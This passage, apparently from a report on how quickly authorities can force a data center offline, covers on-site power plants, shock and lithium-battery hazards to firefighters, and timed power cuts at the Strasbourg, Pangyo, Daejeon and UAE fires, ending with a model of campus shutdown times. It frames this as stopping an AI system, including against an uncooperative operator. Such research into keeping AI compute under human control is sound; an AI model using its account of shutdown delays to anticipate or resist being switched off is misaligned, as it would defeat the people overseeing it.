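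Amazon says the campus is meant to move to grid service when a connection becomes available. The utility could then disconnect the campus, but that would stop the computers only if the on-site plant had closed or could no longer carry the full load. A site that draws half its power from the grid might have to turn off many of its servers after losing the connection, while the rest kept running.

Plants of this kind are spreading quickly. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that US data centers have 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating and 15.8 gigawatts under construction. Developers have announced more than 115 gigawatts in all. Many of those projects may never be built, and some of the plants are only meant to run until the grid connection arrives. Even so,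 with this much capacity already under construction, a shutdown plan that relies on the electric utility will fail at a growing number of sites.

### What the site's engineers know

A firefighter can hear that a generator is running but can't tell which rooms it supplies or which machine will start if it stops. The site's engineers can usually see this on a monitoring screen. They also know the load and remaining charge of each UPS, the fuel in the tanks, and any recent changes missing from the drawings, such as a rented generator or a new link between two buildings. They should also know whether a colleague is working on part of the system.

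The Strasbourg fire shows how much time this knowledge can save. The diesel generators there were set to start automatically, even during a fire, and BEA-RI found no emergency procedure or simple way to stop them. The operator's staff had to disable them, or they would have taken over the load when the utility cut the supply. Staff had turned off the backup power in all four operating buildings within 29 minutes of the first crew's arrival, 22 minutes before the utility disconnected its feed.

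The night shift consisted of a guard and two technicians. On-call staff quickly found more electrical expertise inside and outside the company. BEA-RI considered this help all the more necessary because the fire service had no pre-incident plan for the site. Even so, the responders didn't know precisely how long the batteries would last. An operator could calculate this in advance for several levels of load and include the results in the pre-incident plan.

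Barowy and Dodson recommend in the ASIS International article that the site's engineers be in the command post. With them there, the incident commander can ask for a result, such as shutting off the load in one building while keeping the fire pump running, and the engineers can work out which sources to stop.

If the operator refused to help, the authorities could bring in generator technicians, UPS specialists and power plant engineers from other companies. They would know the machines but not how this site connects them, so they would have to trace the circuits and check each source before touching it. Some might also depend on the operator for future work.

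## Firefighting around live equipment and lithium batteries

Fire crews often reach a burning data center before anyone has cut its power. They must assume the equipment is live until a qualified person confirms it is electrically safe. Lithium batteries are harder to deal with because they stay charged after every breaker is open and can burn for many hours.

### How current can reach a firefighter

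The harm from an electric shock depends mostly on how much current flows through the body. UL, an American product-safety organization, studied the danger to firefighters from solar panels, which, like batteries, cannot be switched off at the source. Its report, *Firefighter Safety and Photovoltaic Installations Research Project* (Backstrom and Dini, 2011), treats up to 2 milliamperes (mA) of direct current as safe. Between 2 and 40 mA, a shock can startle someone into an accident. Between 40 and 240 mA, the muscles may clamp onto the source and breathing can stop. Above 240 mA, the heart may stop beating normally. Alternating current from the grid generally does the same harm at lower currents.

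The current through a person equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance. Backstrom and Dini use 500 ohms as a worst-case resistance. At the 54 volts inside many server racks, the current would be 108 mA, enough to lock the muscles. At the 800 volts that engineers now propose for racks, it would be 1.6 A. Dry skin and dry clothing have much higher resistance, but firefighters who have been handling hoses are usually wet.

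The most obvious way for a firefighter to get a shock is to touch live equipment, by hand or with a metal tool. The US standard of the time required firefighters' boots to pass a 14,000-volt test when dry but set no electrical requirement for gloves. Backstrom and Dini tested both and concluded that they give limited protection, and only while they are intact and dry.

Water can carry current back along a hose stream or across a wet floor. Many older computer rooms have cables under a raised floor, where sprinkler water can collect out of sight. UL found that even metal electrical enclosures built for outdoor weather let in water from a fire hose.

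The ground can also become live if a conductor falls on it. The voltage drops with distance from that point, so a person's feet may be at different voltages, and current then flows up one leg and down the other. People near medium-voltage equipment also risk arc flash and can get a shock without touching it.

OSHA requires workers without electrical training to stay at least 10 feet (3 meters) from exposed overhead lines of up to 50,000 volts, which is a sensible minimum for firefighters outdoors. Indoors, firefighters normally stay out of a medium-voltage room until it is electrically safe.

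### Hose-stream tests

UL's engineers measured how much current returns along a stream of water. They connected a power supply to a copper plate about 30 centimeters square and sprayed the plate from 5 to 20 feet away. A 500-ohm resistor in the circuit represented the firefighter. At most distances they lowered the voltage in steps from 1,000 to 50 volts of direct current. They used a solid-jet (smooth-bore) nozzle with openings of 1 to 1¼ inches and an adjustable nozzle that can also produce fog. The water came from a pond and was more than three times as conductive as the local hydrant water, which made the test more severe.

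The currents with a solid stream, in milliamperes, were:

| Distance | 300 volts | 600 volts | 1,000 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 5.0–5.2 | 9.8–10.1 | 16.3–16.9 |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 0.9–1.6 | 1.9–3.2 | 2.9–5.7 |
| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 0.2–0.9 | 1.1–1.8 | 1.3–2.7 |
| 20 feet (6 m) | – | – | up to 1.5 |

At 1,000 volts, a firefighter using a solid jet would have to stand about 20 feet away to keep the current reliably below 2 mA. Changing the spray pattern helped more than stepping back. With a narrow fog, the engineers detected no current at 1,000 volts from 5 feet. Firefighting foam made little difference. The engineers abandoned the test with salt water, which conducted about 50 times as well as the pond water, because the wet ground alone carried a high current.

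An older British formula gives the current through an unbroken column of water:

I = (πd²/4) × (cV/l)

Here *d* is the diameter of the nozzle, *c* the conductivity of the water, *V* the voltage and *l* the length of the stream. For the 1¼-inch nozzle at 10 feet and 1,000 volts, the formula gives almost 30 mA, but UL measured 3.5 mA. A real jet breaks into drops, and the air between them insulates. This probably also explains why more powerful streams sometimes carried less current.

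Tommasini, Pons and colleagues ran similar tests in Italy at about 250 volts (*Risk of electrocution during fire suppression activities involving photovoltaic systems*, 2014). For 1,000 volts, they calculated much shorter safe distances than UL did, at 0.6 meters for a small nozzle and 1.4 meters for a larger one. After they adjusted for voltage and water, their currents were of the same order as UL's, so the two sets of measurements broadly agree. But their test water was less conductive than the tap water in any of the 18 cities they list, so the short distances look optimistic. A German standard they cite requires 1 meter for a spray and 5 meters for a full jet, at up to 1,500 volts of direct current.

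These distances don't apply directly to medium voltage. In a 13,800-volt system, each conductor is at about 8,000 volts to ground, eight times the highest voltage UL tested. If current rose in proportion, the 1.5 mA that UL measured at 20 feet would become 12 mA, which as alternating current is enough to stop some people from letting go of what they are holding.

This is a crude estimate. IEEE 979, an engineering guide that Backstrom and Dini cite, gives 3 mA for a large solid jet at 20 feet and 4,000 volts, half of what the same scaling would predict. The guide allows water on live equipment of up to 138,000 volts, but only as a last resort, with a spray nozzle, from at least 10 feet away, and with the firefighter not standing in a pool. It dates from 1994 and was written for substations, where there is usually more room to stand back than in a data center.

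UL also sprayed a bare plate, whereas a jet aimed at switchgear can wet the insulation inside and start an arc. A crew would wait for the power to go off unless the fire was very threatening.

### Thermal runaway, gas and stranded energy

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin separator between them, in a flammable liquid. Damage, overheating or a defect can make the cell heat itself. If it produces heat faster than it loses it, the reactions speed up and the cell enters thermal runaway. It may then heat neighboring cells until they fail too. The Sacramento Regional Fire Departments' *Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025), a guideline for fire crews in and around California's capital, lists popping noises and white smoke as common warning signs.

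The smoke contains hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which are flammable, and hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic. The gas causes a fire if it ignites as it leaves the cell, but if it first collects in a closed room, a spark can make it explode. Putting out the flames without cooling the cells can therefore increase the risk of an explosion, because the cells keep producing gas that no longer burns off.

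FM, an insurance company with its own fire laboratory, tested a lithium battery system intended for data centers (Zeng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *UPS Battery Safety*). The researchers started thermal runaway in one module of a 14-module cabinet, with other cabinets alongside. Flames came out of the cabinet after about 17 minutes, and the sprinklers opened at about 24. The fire died down but flared up again at about 29 minutes, and by 42 minutes it had brought down part of the test room's ceiling. The sprinkler water could not easily get inside the cabinet. Modules in the next cabinet grew hot enough that they might have failed too, although the system had already undergone UL 9540A, the usual fire test for such batteries.

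The manufacturer then redesigned the system to pass less heat between modules and let more water in. In the second test, only the first module burned. Design evidently matters a great deal, but the tests covered one product under one starting condition, and many older cabinets in service lack such changes.

Zeng and colleagues also calculated how much free space a room needs to avoid a significant explosion hazard if a single module fails. The system holds about 62 kilowatt-hours per cabinet, or 4.4 per module. Without ventilation, the room needs about 375 cubic meters, roughly the volume of a room 3 meters high and 11 meters square. With strong continuous exhaust, 50 cubic meters would be enough. A UPS that carries 20 MW for five minutes would need 27 of these cabinets, containing 378 modules, so a spreading fire could easily produce more gas than a room designed for one failed module can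 handle.

A fire rarely uses up all the energy in a battery. Some cells keep their charge, and the damage may leave no safe way to drain them. This stranded energy can shock anyone who touches the battery and can restart the fire. Each string in the FM cabinet has 140 cells in series at about 3.7 volts each, so it carries roughly 520 volts even when every cable to the building is disconnected.

The danger can last for months. Technical Safety BC's *Disconnected Electrical Vehicle Charger in Storage Catches Fire* (2025), from a Canadian safety regulator, describes vehicle chargers with built-in batteries that were placed in an outdoor yard in July 2025 at an estimated 70 to 80 percent charge. Nobody monitored them, and one caught fire several months later.

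### The explosion in Surprise, Arizona

On April 19, 2019, a 2 MW lithium battery installation owned by the utility Arizona Public Service exploded in Surprise, a suburb of Phoenix. A cell had gone into thermal runaway that afternoon, and the failure spread through its rack. An automatic system released a gas that suppresses flames but does little to cool cells, so the runaway continued and flammable gas built up inside the closed structure.

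Firefighters found white vapor drifting out when they arrived. A hazardous-materials team measured gas levels outside for about two hours. At about 8 p.m., when the readings had fallen, the team opened the door. The explosion came a few minutes later, seriously injuring four firefighters and throwing one of them more than 70 feet.

The team had been careful by the standards of the time. UL's fire safety institute later found that the firefighters' training had not covered the basic hazards of these batteries, that they had not received the site's emergency plan beforehand, and that they could not determine conditions inside from the monitoring system. Readings taken outside the door did not reliably indicate the gas inside.

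At most building fires, firefighters routinely open a door to look inside and let out smoke. After the explosion in Surprise, Arizona, fire departments began to treat a closed battery room as something that could explode. In the 2026 presentation *Lessons in Fire Department Response to BESS Fires & Incidents*, Michigan fire chief O'Brian calls battery fires a hazard to "contain, isolate, and outlast" rather than extinguish. He concedes that holding back goes against everything the fire service is built to do.

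### Decisions at a battery fire

NFPA 855, the US standard for stationary batteries, covers lithium UPS systems above a modest size as well as grid batteries. Sites already needed an operations plan for their own staff, including how to shut the system down safely. The 2026 edition adds an emergency response plan that covers both staff and the fire service, according to *Emergency Preparedness for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a summary by the clean-energy trade association ACP. Sites must review both plans at least once a year. Engineers use large-scale fire tests and site studies to decide how close firefighters in protective gear may come.

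A new edition has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, and O'Brian warns that many places still use much older ones. At a fire, the crew works from its own department's guideline, and guidelines differ between departments.

The incident commander first needs to know what is burning. For lead-acid batteries, like those at the Strasbourg data center, *Battery, Electric Vehicle and Electrical Storage System Response* (2024), a guideline from Maryland's Montgomery County Fire and Rescue Service, suggests considering a dry chemical powder and neutralizing spilled acid. Lithium-ion cells need cooling, and the guideline recommends water for this. The first report may be wrong. A May 2025 fire in an Oregon data center was reported as a battery fire but had started in a power cabinet, according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026).

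The crew then needs data from the battery's own monitoring system, such as cell temperatures and gas readings. O'Brian says that even the battery's chemistry, its capacity and the location of its disconnects are hard to obtain. Portable instruments are only a partial substitute. A thermal camera shows only the outside of a cabinet, and standard four-gas meters may miss some of the hazards, according to the Sacramento guideline. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, advised battery owners in 2021 to find out whether their data would still be available after the site lost power. If the data would be unavailable, cutting the supply too early could leave the incident commander without the only readings from inside the room.

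Crews then isolate the battery, preferably from a control room or through the site's representative. This stops the battery from charging but, according to the Sacramento guideline, does not make it safe to touch.

For commercial and industrial batteries, the Sacramento Regional Fire Departments tell crews to stay at least 150 feet (46 meters) back. Crews need a site representative's authorization to approach or enter, and must wait if no representative is there. The exception is rescuing someone who can still be saved, after assessing the risk. Montgomery County limits work close to the battery to immediate threats to life, but sets no fixed distance and treats indoor systems separately. The Sacramento distance suits a container in a field better than a battery room, because 150 feet may cover much of a data center.

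The sharpest disagreement is over ventilation. Montgomery County tells its hazardous-materials crews to ventilate the area to reduce explosive and toxic gas, while Sacramento calls for hose lines to be charged and ready before anyone ventilates or enters. Fresh air dilutes the gas, but if the gas was too concentrated to burn, dilution can bring it into the explosive range. Fans that start early and run from outside the room avoid much of this problem, and EPRI recommends considering them at the design stage. The fans need power, so cutting the supply to the whole building may stop the gas from clearing.

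Guidance also differs on whether to put the fire out. EPRI describes the usual practice as applying large amounts of water unless the battery's safety documents advise against it. Montgomery County advises extinguishing visible flames and cooling the neighboring cells, but also suggests letting batteries burn out where that is safe. Sacramento prefers to protect the surroundings and let the battery burn, which it says can take from several hours to days. Letting it burn works when the battery is outdoors with space around it. In a computer room, it may mean losing the floor, and perhaps the building, so crews have a much stronger reason to use water even though it may not reach the cells.

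After the flames are out, someone has to watch for reignition. Sacramento asks for at least 45 minutes without heat, smoke or popping at a home battery. For larger installations, EPRI advises owners to have people ready to take over from the fire service and watch the site for 24 to 48 hours, until specialists come to remove the batteries. Even that may be too short, since the grid battery at Moss Landing, California, caught fire on January 16, 2025, and flared up again about a month later.

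### The Daejeon fire

In September 2025, a lithium battery fire shut down South Korea's main government data center, in Daejeon. *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025) reports that the UPS batteries stood in a computer room, about 60 centimeters from live servers. After the 2022 battery fire at a commercial data center in Pangyo, the National Information Resources Service, which runs the Daejeon center, decided to move its batteries to the basement.

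Contractors had completed two stages of the move without trouble and were preparing for the third when a battery caught fire at about 8:20 p.m. on September 26, burning one worker's face and arm. Talib says the fire started in the basement, but the country's National AI Strategy Committee says in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) that it started in a fifth-floor computer room, which burned out completely.

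Accounts of what the workers had disconnected changed over the following year. The Korea Times' *Gov't, LGES face scrutiny after state data center fire* reported that an official first told reporters the workers had shut off the power before removing the cables, and it also reported industry speculation that they had not. According to w.media's *South Korea DC fire*, police later alleged that the workers had neither cut the power to the batteries nor discharged them properly, and booked five people for professional negligence.

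The state auditor published its findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that workers had dismantled the battery racks without *fully* cutting their power and had not properly insulated the cable ends. The auditor presumed that sparks between two of the racks started the fire. The word "fully" may reconcile the accounts, since the workers could have switched off one supply while the racks stayed live. The two firms doing the work were not registered for electrical construction and had no help from the batteries' manufacturer.

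Firefighters learned that the room contained both lithium batteries and servers only 54 minutes after dispatch, a member of parliament said in The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). The fire service's record of the site did not mention the batteries, because Korean law did not class them as a combustible hazard. Five months before the fire, the data center had turned away a fire safety inspection, saying its server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

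The center's own manual called for staff to cut power to the computer room and bring waterproof sheets before the fire crews arrived. The auditor found that staff did neither and asked the firefighters not to use water. Crews relied at first on carbon dioxide and other gas systems to protect the government's data, which slowed them down, The Asia Business Daily reported the next day. When the flames returned, the firefighters separated the batteries and used a small amount of water.

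About 170 people brought the main blaze under control in roughly 10 hours, but putting the fire out completely took 22. The fire destroyed all 384 batteries that remained in the UPS, according to Batteries News' *Korea*, a repost of a Korean press article. The fire authorities said that only large volumes of water or submersion in tanks worked. Afterward they removed all the batteries and put them in water because they still held electricity, according to Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*.

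Holding back the water probably did the center more harm than good. The servers in that room burned anyway, and the fire had more time to spread heat and smoke. But water could have run down into the rooms below, and the staff had to weigh that danger without a prepared plan. An analysis for the auditor put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the center's own estimate of 59.7 billion.

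All 709 government systems at the site stopped, and the last returned after 95 days. According to early figures in Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, the fire directly damaged only 96 systems. The government said at the time that the air conditioning had failed and that it had switched off the other systems to keep them from overheating.

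On December 3, 2026, South Korea approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026).

### Load off during a battery fire

At Daejeon, most of the computers stopped because people turned them off, while firefighters were dealing with the batteries until the following evening. If the owner had then watched the site for the 24 to 48 hours that EPRI suggests, the watch would have ended 46 to 70 hours after the first spark. The building could have been at load off for nearly all of that time without being electrically safe.

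A battery fire may also leave most of a site running, because fire walls can confine it to one room while redundant equipment carries the load. Somebody still has to cut the power to the equipment that is running. A wide safety zone around the battery room may keep them from reaching the switchgear or generator controls, which makes remote controls much more useful.

Staff can carry out an order to stop an AI system without moving batteries or removing their cables. Once the UPS has stopped supplying the computers, they can leave the battery cabinets in place with monitoring and cooling on. The Daejeon fire started during a planned relocation, without the time pressure of an emergency. Taking batteries apart to make a shutdown more permanent would expose people to the same danger, and a fire could keep crews away from the other power sources for a day or more.

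## Recorded power cuts during data center fires

Fire services have had the power cut at several burning data centers, but public records seldom give the time of each step. The best-documented cases include the 2021 fire in Strasbourg, France, and the 2022 fire in Pangyo, South Korea. A 2026 fire in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is also relevant, but much less is known about it. Only the Strasbourg fire has a nearly complete timeline. All times below are local and use the 24-hour clock.

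### Strasbourg, March 2021

OVH, a French hosting company now called OVHcloud, operated four buildings at its Strasbourg site. Early on March 10, fire broke out almost simultaneously in two ground-floor electrical rooms of one of them, SBG2. One room held batteries and the other held the UPS unit connected to them. BEA-RI investigators reconstructed the events of the night with help from OVH, the fire service and the local utility, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux.

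| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service notifies the utility |
| 00:59 | The first fire crew arrives |
| 01:13 | OVH staff cut the backup power in SBG2 |
| 01:27 | The utility's on-call crew arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH staff cut the backup power in the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The utility cuts the site's supply remotely at the upstream substation |
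| 02:14 | SBG2 still has power, and the whole building is burning |
| 03:28 | The site has no current |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

The fire service notified the utility while the fire engines were still on the road. The utility cut the supply 58 minutes later, but the site still had current for another 98 minutes, a total of 156 minutes after the notification. BEA-RI also records an order to cut the supply at 00:58, and counting from that order would shorten the 58 and 156 minutes to 52 and 150.

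The first crew found heavy smoke on the ground floor and electric arcs in the power room. According to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, the fire service described arcs of more than a meter around the room's outer door. The crew laid out a hose and waited for the power to go off, but the fire forced them to act before all of it was off. By 01:42 they had two hoses working, one of them from a ladder, while the utility supply was still on.

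Cutting the power at OVH's own equipment might have been quicker. Before its crew arrived, the utility said they could not work at the substation that fed SBG2 because it belonged to OVH. By the time the crew reached the site, the fire had grown too large for them to work there anyway. The fire also prevented the crew from getting permission to cut the whole site's supply at OVH's substation. The utility instead disconnected the feed by remote control at the upstream substation.

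The crew spent 35 of the 58 minutes getting to the site. Assessing the situation, agreeing where to cut, and switching took the other 23. The journey looks unnecessary in hindsight, since the utility made the cut remotely. A remote cut at 00:52 would still not have stopped the computers, because the diesel generators would have started, and OVH's staff did not finish disabling those until 01:28. If the utility had cut the feed at 01:28, the batteries would have begun to run down 22 minutes earlier than they did.

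### The current that remained

After 01:50 the site had neither utility nor generator power, so the power still present in SBG2 at 02:14 presumably came from batteries. The utility estimated that the batteries would last about 20 minutes, or until roughly 02:10. BEA-RI treats the fire service's log entry for 02:14 as support for that estimate.

*3.6 million websites taken offline after fire at OVH datacenters*, a forum copy of a post by the internet research firm Netcraft, includes the caption of a graph that tracked the load on a server in Strasbourg. The graph last updated at 01:13 UTC, or 02:13 in France, so the server was still running 23 minutes after the utility cut the supply. The caption doesn't identify the server's building. The server may have lost its network connection before it lost power, in which case it ran for longer.

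Batteries that lasted 20 minutes cannot explain why there was still current at 03:00. BEA-RI does not explain the discrepancy, and its report gives two different times for when the power ended. In the timeline, BEA-RI reports no current on the site from 03:28, but in the analysis it considers the site electrically secured from about 02:30, when it says the firefighters brought their water into action. The firefighters had already been using hoses for some time by then, so BEA-RI presumably means water on a large scale.

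Some of the batteries may have outlasted the estimate because the fire was destroying servers and so reducing the load. If the load fell to about a fifth, they would last 98 minutes instead of 20. The current may also have stopped earlier, and 03:28 may be when somebody confirmed it, since nobody could check inside the burning building with a voltage detector.

The fire service's report gives a different account. *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022), a mailing-list post that summarizes press coverage of it, says the utility's teams arrived at 01:20 and, in the report's words, "encountered difficulties in cutting off the electricity". In this version the utility supply stayed on until 03:28, and even then there was current in the inverters, the parts of a UPS that turn battery power into alternating current.

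BEA-RI is probably more reliable on the utility's cut, because its investigators spoke to the company that did the switching. The firefighters were better placed to know what was still live in the buildings. The 58-minute figure is therefore fairly reliable, but 156 minutes is an uncertain estimate of how long the site took to reach load off. If the fire service was right about the inverters, it took longer. Neither account shows that the site was electrically safe by 03:28.

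Other published times differ by less. The trade publication DCD gives 01:30 for the upstream cut in its summary of the BEA-RI report, which looks like a mistake because the report gives 01:50. *OMGOVHBBQ*, a set of slides from the German computing festival Gulaschprogrammiernacht, gives 01:18 as the time the backup power went off in the last three buildings, ten minutes earlier than in BEA-RI's timeline. The difference could come from a three-page fire service paper that the slides also cite, or it could be a typing error.

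### Lessons from Strasbourg

BEA-RI lists the slow power cut among the reasons the fire spread, along with the building's design, the lack of an automatic extinguishing system and a shortage of water. An earlier cut might not have saved SBG2. By 01:42 the whole first floor was burning, and firefighters could no longer stop the fire from spreading upward. They also had little water to use once the power was off. According to BEA-RI, the one hydrant available delivered less than 60 cubic meters an hour, and the fireboat that made up the shortage arrived at 02:57, more than an hour after the utility's cut.

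BEA-RI concluded that it should be possible to disconnect a data center from the grid without waiting for an outside company. The Strasbourg site had no general cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire. BEA-RI also wanted operators to design simple ways to disable the backup sources, write emergency procedures for using them, and rehearse those procedures with the fire service. It observed that redundant feeds and generators, which are essential in normal operation, can hinder firefighters in an emergency.

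An automatic extinguishing system would have made the power cut less urgent. It can apply water early in a fire, before the power is off, because nobody has to hold a hose near live equipment.

OVH (2022) replied to the investigators in July of that year that fire services had visited all its sites worldwide within four months of the fire. The company said it had set up emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and had rewritten its documents on electrical installations and shutoffs to make them clearer to firefighters. At Strasbourg it had added a water tank of 120 cubic meters. It disputed the finding about the hydrant, saying there had been a second one about 150 meters away, though it didn't know whether anyone had used it.

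OVH was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that customers in parts of a site that an incident had not reached could stay online. Netcraft (2021) reports that the Strasbourg fire did not directly affect the SBG4 building, but that it still went offline because the isolation covered the whole site.

BEA-RI had asked OVH to practice making the electrical installation safe. In its letter, OVH mentions a review of the response with the local fire service but no such exercise, and it sets no target for shutdown time. The changes ought to remove some of the delays of March 2021, but without a timed test it is hard to know how many minutes they would save.

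### Pangyo, October 2022

The South Korean technology company SK C&C owned the data center in Pangyo, on the outskirts of Seoul. Its tenants included Naver, an internet company, and Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, the messaging app most South Koreans use. On October 15, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in a room on the third basement floor. Kakao took more than 127 hours to restore all its services.

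Accounts from the following days disagree about why the servers stopped. Asia Economy's *Jeong Cheong-rae* reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee, who had visited the site, said the servers went down because firefighters needed to use water and someone had to cut the power first. Baek, in *Kakao, SK C&C expected to clash over compensation for messenger service outage*, also attributes the KakaoTalk failure to the power cut, which SK C&C made at the fire service's request. According to Baek, the fire started at 15:19 and the request came 93 minutes later, at 16:52.

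But Kakao's servers had failed long before 16:52. On the day of the fire, the science ministry said that service power went off at about 15:22, according to Lim, in *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident"*. SK C&C later released its manager's call records to show that it had told Kakao about the fire promptly. According to Lee, in *SK C&C "Reported Fire to Kakao Within 4 Minutes"...Tense Standoff*, the records show that a Kakao affiliate phoned at 15:35 to ask why its servers had failed, and Kakao itself phoned at 15:37. The records also confirm Kakao's claim that its servers were down well before the deliberate cut.

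*Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*, by Choi and Cha, summarizes the joint findings that the science ministry, the communications regulator and the National Fire Agency announced on December 6. Power lines ran through the space above the battery room, and no complete barrier stood between the batteries and some of the UPS units. The investigators believed that the early failure happened because heat from the fire damaged those units and stopped them. The later power cut was a precaution against electric leakage while firefighters sprayed water.

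The site therefore lost its power in two stages. The fire cut off part of the supply within minutes. According to Asia Economy's *Park Seong-ha, CEO of SK C&C, Apologizes for Data Center Fire*, this included the supply to the area that held Kakao's equipment. SK C&C cut the rest after the fire service requested it. Daum's *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*, a newspaper report on the findings, describes the loss as total, which is true of the final state but does not distinguish the two stages.

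The sources also disagree on two smaller points. Asia Economy's *Spark from One Battery in Electrical Room* gives the fire's start time as 15:33, but the ministry, the fire service and SK C&C all give 15:19. EPRI's *Failure Event*, a database entry on the fire, states that the fire department cut off the power. In Baek's account, SK C&C cut it off at the fire service's request. Baek's account is more detailed and fits SK C&C's own statements.

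Most of the 93 minutes at Pangyo passed before anyone tried to cut the power, so the figure does not measure how long a cut takes. The building's gas extinguishing equipment operated first, and the fire service also used gas to limit the damage. The fire service asked for the cut once it was clear that gas would not control the fire. The published accounts do not give the time when SK C&C finished cutting the power, so the time from the request to full disconnection, which would be most useful to a planner, is unknown.

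The fire was out by 23:45, nearly seven hours after the request. Power returned at about 05:00 on October 19, more than three days later.

### Consulting the tenants

SK C&C, which ran the building, phoned its tenants before cutting the power because they depended on the servers inside. SK C&C says fire officials had already explained that they would have to use water. It called Kakao at 16:40 to discuss the shutdown, then two Kakao affiliates at 16:42 and 16:43. Kakao says it was notified at 16:53 and had no say. Asia Economy's *"Announced First" VS "Found Out by Phone Call"* covers the argument over whether SK C&C consulted Kakao or only notified it. Both companies had a stake in their versions because a dispute over damages was looming.

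Whichever is right, the calls probably did little to delay the power cut. SK C&C says it started all three calls within about three minutes, before the time Baek gives for the fire service's request. The attempt to fight the fire with gas had taken far longer.

Even a short warning can help a tenant. Kakao started moving traffic to another data center at 17:02, nine minutes after the notice it acknowledges, and argued that it could have recovered faster if SK C&C had shared the situation earlier. But Kakao was also badly prepared, because it could activate its backup system elsewhere only through servers in the burning building. According to Fortune (2022), Hong, a Kakao executive, said that an entire data center had never shut down before and that the company had not planned for it. A landlord who cuts power to a shared building can't foresee every failure of this kind, so there is a fair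 argument for phoning the tenants first when a few minutes' delay will not put anyone in danger.

The government found that SK C&C had a fire manual but no detailed plan or drills for a real fire. It asked the company to make it possible to cut power to each zone separately without sending anyone into the affected area. OVH had described much the same remedy to the French investigators a few months earlier. A National Fire Agency official said at the December briefing that the agency had drafted a procedure for data center fires only the week before, according to Cha, in *[Q&A] Lee Jong-ho*. The country's preparations were still incomplete when the Daejeon fire broke out less than three years later.

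### The United Arab Emirates, March 2026

On March 1, 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE and started a fire. AWS told customers on its service status page that the fire department had shut off both the facility's power supply and its generators while it fought the fire. AWS was then waiting for permission to turn the power back on and expected restoring connections to take several hours.

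AWS reported the impact at about 16:30 local time. Its notice did not include when the fire department arrived, decided to cut the power or finished doing so, so how long the shutdown took to carry out is unknown. The notice also did not mention the batteries, which could have kept some computers running briefly after the generators stopped.

Even so, this is a clear case of a fire service stopping both the utility supply and the backup generation at a site owned by one of the largest cloud companies. Firefighters may have operated the controls themselves, or they may have told AWS's engineers to do it. The wording of a short notice is weak evidence on this point, since EPRI's entry on Pangyo credits the fire department with a cut that the operator apparently made.

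AWS normally decides when to run its own generators, but during the fire it had to wait for the authorities' permission to restore power. The authorities could therefore keep the site off by telling AWS to wait, as long as the company cooperated.

### Comparing the intervals

In this table, the Strasbourg request is the fire service's notice to the utility at 00:52, and the Pangyo request is the one made to SK C&C at 16:52.

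| Interval | Strasbourg, 2021 | Pangyo, 2022 | UAE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm or start of fire to request | 17 min | 93 min | Unknown |
| Request to backup power off | 21 min in SBG2, 36 min in the other buildings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Request to utility supply off | 58 min | Unknown | Unknown |
| Utility supply off to no current | 98 min, disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Request to no current | 156 min, disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
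| Alarm or start of fire to fire out | 9 h 27 min | 8 h 26 min | Unknown |
| Request to power restored | Not comparable, because the fire destroyed part of the site | About 84 h | Unknown |

Every measured switching time in the table comes from Strasbourg, so an average or typical range would be meaningless, and 58 minutes could be unusually fast or slow.

The difference between 17 and 93 minutes is mostly due to the firefighters' tactics. In Strasbourg, the fire service contacted the utility before its first crew arrived. At Pangyo, firefighters first tried to fight the fire without water. Deciding early lets people work in parallel. In Strasbourg, the utility's crew was driving to the site while OVH's staff disabled the generators. If one had waited for the other, the cut would have come well over an hour after the notice.

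These operators also had strong reasons to help. OVH called the fire service and disabled its own generators, and SK C&C cut its own supply when the fire service asked. If OVH had refused, the utility could still have opened the upstream feed at 01:50, but the generators would have taken over and most of the computers outside the fire would have kept running. A shutdown against the operator's wishes would very probably take longer than the one in Strasbourg, but these cases give no basis for estimating how much longer.

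The fires sped up the power cuts in some ways and slowed them in others. They gave everyone a reason to accept a shutdown, which data center operators normally try hard to avoid, and at Pangyo the fire disconnected part of the load. But at Strasbourg the fire kept the utility's crew away from the customer's substation and made it hard to check whether the current had stopped. In an undamaged building of similar size, with a willing operator, engineers could reach all their controls and would probably need less than 58 minutes to cut the supply. However, the backup system would be in full working order, so the batteries might take at least as long to run down as they did in Strasbourg.

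Investigators published so much about the two better-documented fires largely because both became national news. An operator that shuts down one room after a small electrical fire has little reason to publish the times, so the public record probably leaves out many of the faster and easier cuts. The recorded sites are also fairly small, and none is comparable to a campus of several hundred megawatts. The remote zone cut-offs that OVH and the South Korean government wanted could make later shutdowns much faster, but neither OVH's letter nor the accounts of the South Korean findings include a timed test of one.

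## How long the forced shutdown of a campus takes

Public records don't show how long it takes to cut the power to a large data center campus, so any estimate has to be built from the separate steps. With plausible inputs for a campus of eight buildings, shutting off the load would take about one to five and a half hours if the operator helps, and roughly half a day to four days if the operator refuses entry. Making the same campus electrically safe could take five hours to a week.

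### The time model

A shutdown starts with a decision. People who can operate the equipment then travel to the site, get inside and stop the power sources in each building, and someone checks that the computers have lost power. The times for steps done in sequence add up, but stopping two sources in parallel takes only as long as the slower one.

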